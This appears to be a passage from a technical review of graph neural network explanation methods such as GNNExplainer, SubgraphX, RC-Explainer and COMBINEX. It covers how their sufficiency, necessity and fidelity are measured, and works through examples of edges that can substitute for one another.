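To see how closely real masks follow this theory, He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer with a baseline that gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. On a one-layer GNN that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, the average similarity was 0.998. On a four-layer GNN that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, it was 0.85.

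GNNExplainer gave edges to the opposing colour the same low scores as irrelevant edges. When He and Mishne used it to explain the opposite label, it selected the evidence against the original prediction. Subtracting the masks for the opposite label from those for the original label gave scores with a similarity of 0.97 to the full gradients.

They also tested three common GNN types with one to five layers on eight real datasets. In node classification, few gradients changed sign as the edge weight went from 1 to 0, so the condition for their result mostly held. In graph classification, almost all did. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive gradients there, perhaps because the penalties tend to preserve the sign at full weight, but the proof does not cover this case. The proof also applies to each edge with the others held fixed, so it may not account for edges that depend on each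 other.

### Scoring parts of the graph together

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches among connected subgraphs instead of scoring edges one by one. It starts with the input graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. It stops when the subgraph is small enough.

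Even a small graph allows too many sequences of removals to try them all. SubgraphX therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries a sequence of removals repeatedly (20 times in the experiments) and increasingly favours removals that led to high scores. At each step it considers only 12 nodes for removal, either those with the fewest edges or those with the most. Starting with the nodes with the most edges made the search five times faster but the explanations slightly worse.

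The score of a subgraph is an estimate of its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much a player adds to different groups of other players. Here the whole candidate subgraph counts as one player, and each nearby node outside it counts as another. SubgraphX draws 100 random groups of the outside nodes and averages

f(group with the candidate) − f(group alone),

where f is the GNN's probability for the predicted label. Nodes that belong to neither the group nor the candidate keep their edges but have all their features set to zero, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

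In the running example, suppose the messages along a, b and c come from the features of three outer nodes, and a positive prediction counts as 1. The subgraph with a and c raises the output from 0 to 1 whether or not b is present, so it scores 1. The subgraph with b and c scores 1 for the same reason. The subgraph with a and b adds 0 without c and 1 with c, so it scores 0.5. The two correct subgraphs tie, and SubgraphX returns only one of them.

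On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Yuan and colleagues measured fidelity as the drop in the prediction after removing the explanation. SubgraphX reached 0.55, GNNExplainer 0.19 and PGExplainer 0.18. This comparison somewhat favours SubgraphX, because some of its random groups contain most of the other nodes, so its score already rewards subgraphs whose removal lowers the prediction. The losses of the other two methods only test the subgraph on its own.

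Individual examples are even harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues consider SubgraphX successful when it selects carbon rings in mutagenic molecules, but Luo and colleagues consider the rings in a GNNExplainer explanation a mistake because harmless molecules have them too.

RC-Explainer builds the subgraph up instead of cutting it down. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, start with no edges and add one at a time. The contribution of a new edge is

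p_full × ln(p_with / p_without),

where p_full is the probability of the predicted label on the full graph, and the other two are its probabilities on the chosen edges with and without the new one. The contribution thus depends on which edges are already in the explanation.

To apply this to the running example, let the probability of a positive label be σ(2s − 5), where s is the sum of the messages. This probability is above one half exactly when s is at least 3.

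| Edges already chosen | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.95 | – |
| c and a | – | 0.25 | – |

Choosing the largest contribution each time gives c first and then either a or b. Once a is in the explanation, b's contribution falls from 0.95 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues take a contribution near zero to mean that the edge is redundant given the earlier ones or does not help to explain the prediction. An edge that the model ignores would have a low contribution at every step, so a fall is better evidence of redundancy than a low value. However, RC-Explainer outputs a ranked list of edges, which does not show the fall.

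Trying every edge at every step is slow for large graphs, so Wang and colleagues train a network to choose edges. The network assigns each remaining edge a probability, and reinforcement learning makes choices with high rewards more likely. The reward is the edge's contribution, plus 1 if the GNN now makes the original prediction and minus 1 if it does not. The network can choose any remaining edge, so the subgraph may be disconnected.

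With 10% of the edges, RC-Explainer recovered the original prediction more often than the best alternative, by 13.6% on molecules and 25.5% on Reddit threads. On graphs that describe the objects in an image, its overall accuracy only matched that of a gradient method. Wang and colleagues suggest that node features matter more in these graphs, and RC-Explainer doesn't select features.

They use the two N=O bonds of an NO2 group as an example of edges that work together. Their GNN gives a 72% probability that the molecule is mutagenic from one bond and 95% from both. But 72% is already enough to label the molecule mutagenic, so the second bond is redundant if only the label matters.

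### Edges whose removal changes the prediction

CF-GNNExplainer is a counterfactual method for node labels. According to *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025), it trains a matrix of perturbations that removes edges until the label changes, and the removed edges are the explanation. In the running example, the smallest such explanation is c alone. Removing both a and b would also make the prediction negative, but it takes one more edge.

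RCExplainer, which is unrelated to RC-Explainer, also requires the selected edges themselves to account well for the prediction. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues criticise CF-GNNExplainer for ignoring this. They also argue that explanations optimised for a single graph can overfit noise in that graph, so that a slight change to it leads to a very different explanation.

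RCExplainer therefore starts from boundaries that many graphs share. A GNN for graph classification summarises each graph as one vector before its final layers. If those layers use piecewise linear functions, flat boundaries divide the space of these vectors into regions where every graph gets the same label. There are too many boundaries to list, so RCExplainer samples some, then combines them step by step into a region that contains many training graphs with the desired label and few with other labels.

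Next, RCExplainer trains a small network that takes the representations of an edge's two end nodes and returns the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. The loss encourages two outcomes:

- The selected edges on their own give a graph inside the region, so the prediction stays the same.
- The graph without these edges falls outside the region, so the prediction changes.

Edges with a probability above 0.5 form the explanation. Because the same boundaries apply to many graphs, Bajaj and colleagues expect small changes in one graph to have little effect on its explanation.

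CF², which Giorgi and colleagues list as CFF, also combines the two aims. Its factual objective ensures that the selected edges contain enough information for the prediction, and its counterfactual objective ensures that the prediction depends on them. In the running example, c alone fails the factual part because it is not sufficient. Edges a and c together pass both parts, since they are enough by themselves and b is not enough without them. The same is true of b and c. Combining the objectives makes the explanation more complete but still leaves two equally good answers.

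COMBINEX, Giorgi and colleagues' own method, can change node features as well as remove edges. It minimises

η × L_CE + (1 − α) × L_E + α × L_X.

The first term, L_CE, pushes the prediction towards a different label. The factor η is meant to switch this term off once the label has changed (the published pseudo-code reverses this condition, apparently by mistake). L_E and L_X measure how much the edges and features, respectively, have changed. A larger α penalises feature changes more and edge removals less.

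COMBINEX measures changes to discrete features by their absolute size and changes to continuous features by their square, so it penalizes large changes to continuous features especially heavily. It keeps every feature within a permitted range. During the search, edges can have fractional weights, as in GNNExplainer, and COMBINEX then applies a threshold to determine which edges to remove. It returns the changed graph with the lowest loss.

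Suppose a GNN rejects a loan application because the applicant has missed payments and has a link to a known fraudster. An explainer that can only remove edges might report the link. COMBINEX might instead report that two fewer missed payments would have led to approval, if that change has a smaller penalty. Either change would reverse the decision, and the choice between them depends partly on α, which the user sets.

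### Comparing representations instead of labels

Different substructures can lead to the same label, so an explainer that only has to preserve the label gets little guidance about which to select. In *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train the explainer to match the GNN's internal representation of the graph. They argue that matching it directly would not work well, because the representation mixes relevant and irrelevant parts and small subgraphs tend to have different representations from whole graphs.

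The IDEA framework first separates the relevant parts of the graph from the rest. It learns two codebooks, or short lists of typical vectors. For each node, it finds the first-codebook vector closest to the node's representation, subtracts it, and finds the second-codebook vector closest to the remainder. The training loss favours first-codebook vectors that give the GNN no information about the label, and second-codebook vectors that lead to the GNN's original prediction. The second codebook thus becomes a list of patterns that matter for predictions.

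IDEA then removes the irrelevant part from the whole graph's representation and measures how far the rest is from each of these patterns. It also measures the explanation's distance from each pattern, and trains the explainer to make the two sets of distances match. The explainer can be a network like PGExplainer's.

Yin and colleagues report average improvements of 48.71% in precision and 4.45% in ROC-AUC, which measures how well an explainer ranks the correct edges above others. Adding IDEA to existing explainers improved them by up to 10.70%.

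This approach may help explanations include substitutes. If a molecule contains both NH2 and NO2 and either would make it mutagenic, a loss based on the label does not penalise an explanation for leaving one out. A loss based on representations could penalise the omission if the codebook has separate entries for the two groups. The explanation would then be more likely to include both, but it would not show that either one alone is enough.

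### Models that select before they predict

The methods so far are all post-hoc. A self-explainable GNN instead makes the selection part of the model. A selector scores the edges and picks a subgraph, and a predictor then computes the label from that subgraph alone. Training adjusts both to predict the correct label, usually with a penalty or limit that keeps the subgraph small. Wang and colleagues call this kind of explanation intrinsic.

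The selector in a self-explainable model can work much like PGExplainer's network, including the random edge weights during training. But PGExplainer leaves the GNN unchanged and uses the GNN's predictions as its target, while a self-explainable model uses the true label and trains the predictor on the subgraphs the selector provides. The predictor's training therefore includes small subgraphs, which may be absent from an ordinary GNN's training data.

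Edges that the selector removes completely cannot reach the predictor, but they can still affect the prediction because the selector sees the whole graph when it decides what to keep. In the running example, a selector could pass on a and c whenever a is present, and b and c otherwise. The explanation for the original graph would be a and c, which would not show that the model would have used b if a had been missing.

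A self-explainable GNN also can't explain a model already in use, because it is itself a new model that someone has to train. Bajaj and colleagues make the same objection to explanation methods that add attention layers to a GNN and retrain it.

### The methods side by side

Each method returns one explanation per prediction. SubgraphX comes closest to producing several, since it scores many subgraphs during its search, but it reports only the highest-scoring one.

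| Method | What it selects | Kept or removed | Connected | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Edges and features | Kept | Yes, through a final step | One |
| PGExplainer | Edges | Kept | Not required | One |
| GraphMask | Edges in each layer | Kept | Not required | One set per layer |
| SubgraphX | Nodes with their edges | Added to random groups of other nodes | Yes | One |
| RC-Explainer | Edges in sequence | Kept | Not required | One ranked list |
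| CF-GNNExplainer | Edges | Removed | Not required | One |
| RCExplainer | Edges | Both | Not required | One |
| CF² | Edges | Both | Not required | One |
| COMBINEX | Edges and feature values | Edges removed, features changed | Not required | One |
| IDEA | Edges | Kept | Not required | One |
| Self-explainable GNN | Usually edges | Kept | Depends on the selector | One |

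## What does an explanation subgraph claim, and how is the claim checked?

A factual explanation is a claim that its edges are enough for the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation is a claim that removing its edges would change the prediction. Researchers check both claims by altering the graph and rerunning the GNN, and the result depends heavily on how they alter the graph.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal sufficient sets

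A set of edges is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only those edges remain. It is necessary if removing all of them changes the prediction. In the running example, (a OR b) AND c, the sufficient sets are {a, c}, {b, c} and the full set. The necessary sets are {c}, {a, b} and every larger set that contains one of these. An edge in a necessary set may not be necessary by itself, since removing only a or only b doesn't change the prediction.

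A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. Here the minimal sufficient sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. Logicians call such sets prime implicants, and Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use them to explain the decisions of classifiers with discrete features. In one of their examples, which has the same form as the running example, a classifier decides positively because an instance has the characteristic x₂ and at least one of y₂ and z₁. The "sufficient reasons" for this decision are {x₂, y₂} and {x₂, z₁}. The "necessary reasons" are the conditions "x₂" and "y₂ or z₁", which correspond to the minimal necessary sets {c} and {a, b}.

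The complete list of minimal sufficient sets determines the rule for the edges that are present. For example, the sets {a, c} and {b, c} give the rule (a OR b) AND c. But the list can be long. A prediction that needs one edge from each of ten separate pairs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, which requires the label to stay the same on every subgraph of the full graph that contains the explanation. In the earlier example, a node has two edges with message 3 and one with message −4, so the messages sum to 2 and the label is positive. One edge with message 3 is enough to make the label positive, but adding the edge with message −4 makes it negative. Under the stricter definition, the minimal sufficient set is therefore both edges with message 3. The two definitions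 agree in the running example because adding an edge there never turns a positive prediction negative.

### Two fidelity scores

Fidelity scores turn sufficiency and necessity into matters of degree. Let p(G) be the probability of the original label on the full graph G, R the explanation, and G∖R the graph without it. In the notation of Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, the two standard scores are

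Fid− = |p(G) − p(R)|

Fid+ = |p(G) − p(G∖R)|.

A low Fid− means the explanation preserves the prediction, and a high Fid+ means the prediction depends on the explanation. In the running example, the probability of a positive label is again σ(2s − 5), where s is the sum of the messages. This gives 0.95 for the full graph.

| Explanation | Sufficient | Necessary | Fid− (lower is better) | Fid+ (higher is better) |
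|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| c | no | yes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| a, b | no | yes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| a, c | yes | yes | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| b, c | yes | yes | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| a, b, c | yes | yes | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The two minimal sufficient sets tie, as they should. But the whole graph has the best value in both columns, so fidelity means little without a limit on the explanation's size. The sets {c} and {a, b} also tie, although they share no edge.

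Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, use signed differences instead of absolute ones. Their sufficiency score can be negative, which happens when the explanation gives the label a higher probability than the full graph does. Because most explainers return numbers instead of a subgraph, they compute each score at 100 cutoffs and average the results. With F_suf and F_com for the signed versions of Fid− and Fid+, they combine the two as

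2(1 − F_suf)F_com / ((1 − F_suf) + F_com).

With the table's values, this formula gives 0.84 for {a, c} and 0.97 for the whole graph. GraphFramEx, a 2022 evaluation framework, also computes a single "characterization score" from fidelity.

### Graphs the model has never seen

Both scores depend on the GNN's output for a graph with missing parts, and that graph may be unlike anything in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. For example, removing a carbon ring from a molecule in MUTAG can leave a few unattached nitrogen and oxygen atoms. If the prediction changes, the GNN may have relied on the ring, or its output may just be erratic on such an unusual input.

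Distribution shift matters especially for substitutes. Suppose edges a and b always occur together in the training graphs. The rules "(a OR b) AND c" and "a AND b AND c" then fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the GNN learns. Deleting b shows what this GNN predicts without it, but a second GNN, trained on the same data from different starting weights, might make the opposite prediction.

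Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, reviewed 19 earlier papers. They counted 16 that measured sufficiency, of which 14, including GraphFramEx and the comparison by Longa and colleagues, did not account for distribution shift.

One remedy, robust fidelity, removes only a random subset of the edges in question, repeats this many times and averages the change in the prediction. The altered graphs stay closer to real ones, but the averaging weakens the signal. In the running example, edge a alone is not sufficient, so keeping only a always changes the label. If each of the other edges is instead removed with a probability of 0.3, the label changes only when c is removed, which happens 30% of the time. Proszewska and Siddharth similarly sample subgraphs that contain the explanation plus some of the rest of the graph.

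Another remedy is to replace parts instead of deleting them. Azzolin and colleagues test sufficiency partly by replacing everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph in the dataset. Both parts of the new graph are then realistic, although their combination may not be. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) replaces node features with values from a typical example that has a different prediction. It also compares an explainer's ranking with random rankings. Removing random edges produces unfamiliar graphs too, so the comparison helps account for that effect.

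### Scores that disagree

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing how the graphs were altered. Azzolin and colleagues write the existing scores in a common form, as the average change in output over a probability distribution of altered graphs, where both the distribution and the measure of change must be chosen. They prove that for some models and graphs, changing only the distribution can move a score across its entire range.

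They also tried this on three models that select a subgraph before predicting. When the alterations included swapping in parts of other graphs, LECI's explanations scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT's scored 78. When the alterations only deleted random edges, GSAT's scored 84 and LECI's scored 82. These gaps are about as large as the standard deviations, so the proof is better evidence than the reversed ranking.

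A more systematic flaw of necessity scores is that they do not account for useless edges in the explanation. Suppose the running example has an extra edge d that has no effect on the GNN's output. The table shows how often the label changes under three ways of deleting edges from the explanation.

| Explanation | Delete all of it | Delete each edge with probability 0.3 | Delete one random edge |
|---|---|---|---|
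| c | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| a, c, d | 1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |

The first two columns correspond to Fid+ and its robust version, and neither penalises adding d. Deleting a fixed number of edges does penalise it, because each useless edge makes it less likely that the deletion removes c. Azzolin and colleagues propose this third approach and base the number of deletions on the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust fidelity rose only from 18 to 21, while their score fell from 54 to 34.

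In the third column, a receives the same penalty as d. Deleting a does not change the label as long as b remains in the graph, so this test cannot distinguish an edge that has a substitute from an edge that the model ignores.

Requiring perfect scores does not help either. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They consider injective GNNs, which never map different inputs to the same representation. Whatever such a GNN has learned, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is the node's whole computation graph, and the only one of a graph's label is the whole graph. In the running example, removing b always changes the sum of the messages, so b has to be in the explanation if any change in output counts.

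### What self-explainable GNNs optimise for

A self-explainable GNN predicts from the subgraph it selects. The usual training losses for these models add a penalty for selecting edges to the ordinary prediction loss. Azzolin and colleagues formally analyze what these losses reward, assuming that the selector either keeps or drops each edge and that the predictor labels every graph correctly, including subgraphs. Under these assumptions, the prediction loss cannot improve further and only the penalty remains, so the total loss is lowest exactly when the model selects the smallest subgraph that has the same label as the full graph. They call this subgraph a trivial explanation.

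A trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a minimal sufficient set in the strict sense whenever the rule only requires that the graph contain some pattern, such as a ring or a star, because adding more of the graph to the subgraph cannot remove the pattern. Many tasks have rules of this kind, including most benchmarks with planted motifs. Even then, the loss favours the smallest pattern. If a prediction could rest either on one edge or on a separate group of three edges, the explanation would be the one edge, and the larger minimal sufficient set would never appear.

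Other rules make trivial explanations ambiguous. Azzolin and colleagues compare two classifiers:

- One labels a graph positive if it contains at least one edge.
- The other labels a graph positive if every node has at least one edge.

Both classifiers label a triangle positive, and the trivial explanation for both is any single edge with its two end nodes. The explanations also match for every other graph on which the classifiers agree, so no collection of them can show which classifier is in use. Minimal sufficient sets in the strict sense can distinguish the two. For the "every node" classifier, a single edge of the triangle is not enough, because adding the third node without its edges makes the label negative. Its minimal sufficient sets are the pairs of edges, since each pair reaches all three nodes.

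Explanations of negative predictions can be even stranger. Suppose one of three nodes has no edges, so the "every node" classifier predicts "negative". Any of the three nodes is then a valid trivial explanation, because each has no edges once it is taken out of the graph. A user would expect the explanation to be the node that had no edges in the original graph.

Trivial explanations can also have no necessity. Suppose a graph has two edges and the label requires only one, so that either edge can substitute for the other. Removing the edge in the explanation leaves the other to support the prediction. More generally, Azzolin and colleagues find that an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency if it contains a minimal sufficient set, and non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal sufficient set. In the running example, {a, b} meets the necessity condition but is not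 sufficient, and {a, c} meets both conditions.

Training models to find minimal sufficient sets directly would take a lot of computation, because checking a candidate can require running the model on every subgraph that contains it. The sets can also be very large. Under the "every node" rule, for example, the explanation has to reach every node in the graph.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose dual-channel GNNs, which don't have to express every reason as a subgraph. One channel is a self-explainable GNN, and the other applies a linear rule to the sum of all node features. A small network learns how to combine them. They tested this design on three synthetic and five real datasets.

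When the label depended on whether red or blue nodes were more common in the graph, the combined model used only the rule. Switching the rule off reduced its accuracy from about 100% to 50%. When the label required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the model used both channels and again reached 100%, compared with 95% and 99% for two ordinary self-explainable GNNs. The rule checked for the red nodes, so the subgraph could show the cycle.

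On the real datasets, accuracy changed by at most two points. Results on graphs unlike the training data were mixed. One model improved from 55% to 93% on the task with cycles and red nodes but fell from 62% to 43% on one version of a motif task.

### Selected subgraphs that the model does not rely on

Azzolin and colleagues describe several ways a self-explainable GNN can, in practice, use information from outside its explanation. Many selectors give unwanted edges a low score instead of zero, so weak messages still pass along them. The final readout may include nodes outside the explanation, and some predictors receive the selector's internal representations, which contain information about the whole graph.

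Fixing these leaks helped only some models. Requiring scores of exactly zero raised the RAGE model's faithfulness from 33 to 46 on two datasets, but it reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% on another, probably because exact zeros make training by gradient descent difficult. Limiting the readout to the explanation was safer, and improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases on the datasets where a small explanation made sense.

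A more serious failure is possible even without leaks. A model can be perfectly accurate while its explanations contain only irrelevant nodes. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs whose label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither of which affects the label. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The predictor only has to learn that violet means "more blue".

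The earlier formal analysis excluded this case by assuming that the predictor labels subgraphs correctly. Without that assumption, the selector and predictor can learn any code that produces correct predictions. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the lowest possible loss in this way.

To find out whether existing tests detect the problem, they trained models on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations. Accuracy mostly stayed close to normal. They then altered the graph up to 50 times per explanation, in the ways each test allows, and rejected the explanation if any alteration gave the wrong result, which for a sufficiency test is a changed label. Since all the explanations were bad, an ideal test would reject 100% of them. The table shows the range of rejection rates across three models.

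| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swapping in parts of other graphs | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The authors propose their own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It considers any subgraph that contains the explanation and is contained in the full graph, as the strict definition of sufficiency requires, and takes the largest change in output. The other tests allow only certain alterations, and each misses some insufficient explanations. In the coloured graphs, deleting edges has no effect on a model that counts nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the model selects green again and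 the explanation passes.

Similar explanations appeared in models that the team trained normally, though with settings that favoured small explanations. On handwritten digits, a model called SMGNN was 87% accurate while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On MUTAG, both models tended to highlight single atoms instead of chemical groups, and EST rejected 65% of explanations from GSAT and 75% from SMGNN.

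EST can reject a good explanation, because it rejects if even one prediction changes among 50 altered graphs, and distribution shift could cause that change. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations. EST can also accept a bad explanation, because it cannot detect superfluous parts. On the sentence dataset, it rejected none of GSAT's explanations, which consisted of the entire graph.

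### How the explainers compare

Explanations can be scored in many ways, and comparisons of explainers have not produced one winner. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN designs and six datasets, measuring both fidelity and plausibility, which is agreement with a known correct explanation. For graph labels, SubgraphX had the best average rank across GNN designs on both measures, and explainers that score edges did better than those that score nodes. For node labels, the explainers that score nodes did better.

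Graph convolutional networks were the easiest GNNs to explain on average, and graph isomorphism networks, which distinguish more graph structures, were the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers developed most explainers on graph convolutional networks. Their rankings use only the class that each explainer explained best, so they may not reflect poor results on other classes.

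Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. To test each explanation, they removed edges or replaced features one by one, starting with those the explainer scored highest. Their main measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the model's output has fallen further than under a random ranking, so about 0.5 means no better than chance.

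| Task | Input×Gradient, edges | GNNExplainer, edges | GraphMask, edges | GNNExplainer, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node labels | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Numerical values for nodes | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Edge labels | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Numerical values for edges | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, did far better on edges than GNNExplainer and took under 0.03 seconds per explanation. Values below 0.5 may be partly due to ties, which the measure counts as failures.

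GNNExplainer learns its masks from the model's gradients, although Nerini and colleagues attribute its weak edge scores to a lack of access to the model's internals and a reliance on random perturbations. He and Mishne found that the masks mostly reflect only the signs of these gradients, which is a likelier reason for the weak scores. In addition, pertinence measures the effect of removing edges, whereas GNNExplainer optimises for keeping them.

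This comparison leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because Nerini and colleagues required each method to have an open-source licence, cover all task types and score both edges and features. It therefore isn't evidence against the earlier result for SubgraphX.

Results can also depend on the dataset. For a graph isomorphism network, Proszewska and Siddharth measured the overlap between explanations and known motifs, where 1 is a perfect match. On a synthetic dataset with two motifs, GNNExplainer scored 0.25 and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline input and the actual one, scored 0.50. On MUTAG, both scored 0.77. These figures are optimistic because the team chose the cutoff that gave the best overlap, which a user could not do without knowing the correct answer.

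In some datasets, a label can have several correct explanations. In one that Longa and colleagues use, a node's label depends on its distance from an infected node, and more than one shortest path may connect the two. They compare the explanation with each path and keep only the highest score. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score by finding one path, even if it doesn't show that another path would have led to the same label.

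## Can a single subgraph show that one input could replace another?

A subgraph that preserves the prediction does not show whether an input outside it could have replaced one inside it. A subgraph whose removal changes the prediction can sometimes show this, but a search for the smallest such subgraph tends to miss the one that does. The calculations with edges a, b, c and d that support these claims are worked examples, not published findings.

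### Different rules with the same explanation

Suppose a graph contains edges a, b and c. One GNN predicts "positive" when a AND c holds, and a second does so when (a OR b) AND c holds. Both predict "positive" for this graph, and {a, c} is a minimal sufficient set for both. If an explainer returns {a, c}, the user cannot tell which GNN is in use, and so cannot tell whether b has no effect, as in the first GNN, or could replace a, as in the second.

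This problem is milder than the one with Azzolin and colleagues' two classifiers, which share all their trivial explanations. Here, {b, c} is a minimal sufficient set for the second GNN but not the first. A user who saw both sets would know that a and b are alternatives, but the explainers described earlier return only one of them.

Testing necessity adds some information. Suppose the graph also contains an edge d, and compare four possible rules.

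| Test | a AND c | (a OR b) AND c | (a OR d) AND c | (a OR (b AND d)) AND c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only a and c | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Remove a | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Remove c | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Remove a and c | negative | negative | negative | negative |

Removing a distinguishes the first rule from the other three. If the prediction stays the same without a, the remaining edges must include a sufficient set, so one or more edges outside the explanation can replace a. The other three columns are identical, so the replacement could be b, d, or b and d together, and the user can't tell which by keeping or removing only edges in {a, c}. To find out, the user would have to remove a together with edges from outside the explanation.

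### How an edge mask settles an OR

GNNExplainer adjusts all edge masks at once, so its mask values might contain a trace of b even if the final subgraph does not. To check this, fix the mask of c at 1 and write a and b for the other two mask values. If each edge were present with a probability equal to its mask, at least one would be present with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose the GNN's probability of "positive" follows this formula. With a size penalty of 0.1 per edge, the loss is

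L = −ln(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) + 0.1(a + b).

| a | b | Prediction loss | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.288 | 0.100 | 0.388 |

Keeping either edge alone gives a loss of 0.100, the lowest possible value. The lowest loss with equal masks is about 0.190. If both masks are 1 − u, the derivative of the loss is zero when u = 0.1(1 − u²), which gives u ≈ 0.099 and masks of about 0.90.

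This equal solution is a saddle point. The loss rises if both masks increase or decrease together, but it falls if one increases and the other decreases. For example, masks of 0.95 and 0.85 cost 0.188. The derivative of the loss with respect to a, minus the derivative with respect to b, is

(b − a) / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a is larger than b, this is negative, so gradient descent widens the gap between them. The next table shows gradient descent applied directly to the mask values, with a step size of 0.2 and the values kept between 0 and 1.

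| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

b's mask rises at first, because both edges make a positive prediction more likely. Once a's mask reaches 1, b no longer improves the prediction and only adds to the size penalty, so its mask falls to zero. If the starting values were swapped, b would remain instead of a.

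In practice, the starting values are random. According to He, Mishne and colleagues, both the original GNNExplainer code and PyTorch Geometric draw them from a distribution with an average of 0.5. They also show that the entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, and then speeds up the movement begun by the first step, as long as the gradient keeps its sign. This condition fails for edge b, whose gradient changes sign partway through. The first step raises both masks above 0.5, so a strong entropy penalty could push both to 1 and hold them there. Stopping early could also leave both masks high, as they are after step 5.

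The explanation would then be {a, b, c}, which would be no more informative, because a GNN that requires all three edges has the same explanation. If both edges have high mask values, the GNN may require only one of them, or it may require both.

Repeated runs produce different explanations. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared GNNExplainer's explanations of the same GNN across three random seeds, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The coefficient was around 0.5, which is what two six-edge explanations would score if they shared four edges. The quality of the explanations stayed stable across seeds.

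*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measured how many edges differed between runs when each explanation consisted of the six highest-scoring edges. On Tree-Grid, an average of 4.39 edges differed for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer.

The OR example predicts that edges will change between runs while quality stays the same, but this pattern is weak evidence of substitutes. The changing edges could also be ones that the GNN ignores and the explainer included by chance. The same 2023 paper treats the variation as a defect and adds an alignment step that reduces GNNExplainer's distance to 2.13. If some of the variation comes from substitutes, making the runs agree would remove evidence of them.

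### When the GNN adds the two messages

The same rule can produce different masks if the GNN computes it differently. In the original running example, the GNN adds the messages, and the probability of "positive" is σ(2s − 5), where s is their sum. With the mask of c at 1, this becomes σ(2(a + b) − 1). The prediction loss and the size penalty then depend only on the total a + b, so shifting mask value from one edge to the other changes neither.

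With a size penalty of 0.1, the best total mask weight is about 1.97, which keeps both edges almost fully. One edge is enough for the label, but the second raises the label's probability enough to outweigh the added penalty. With a size penalty of 0.54, the best total is about 1, and masks of 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give the same loss of 0.853.

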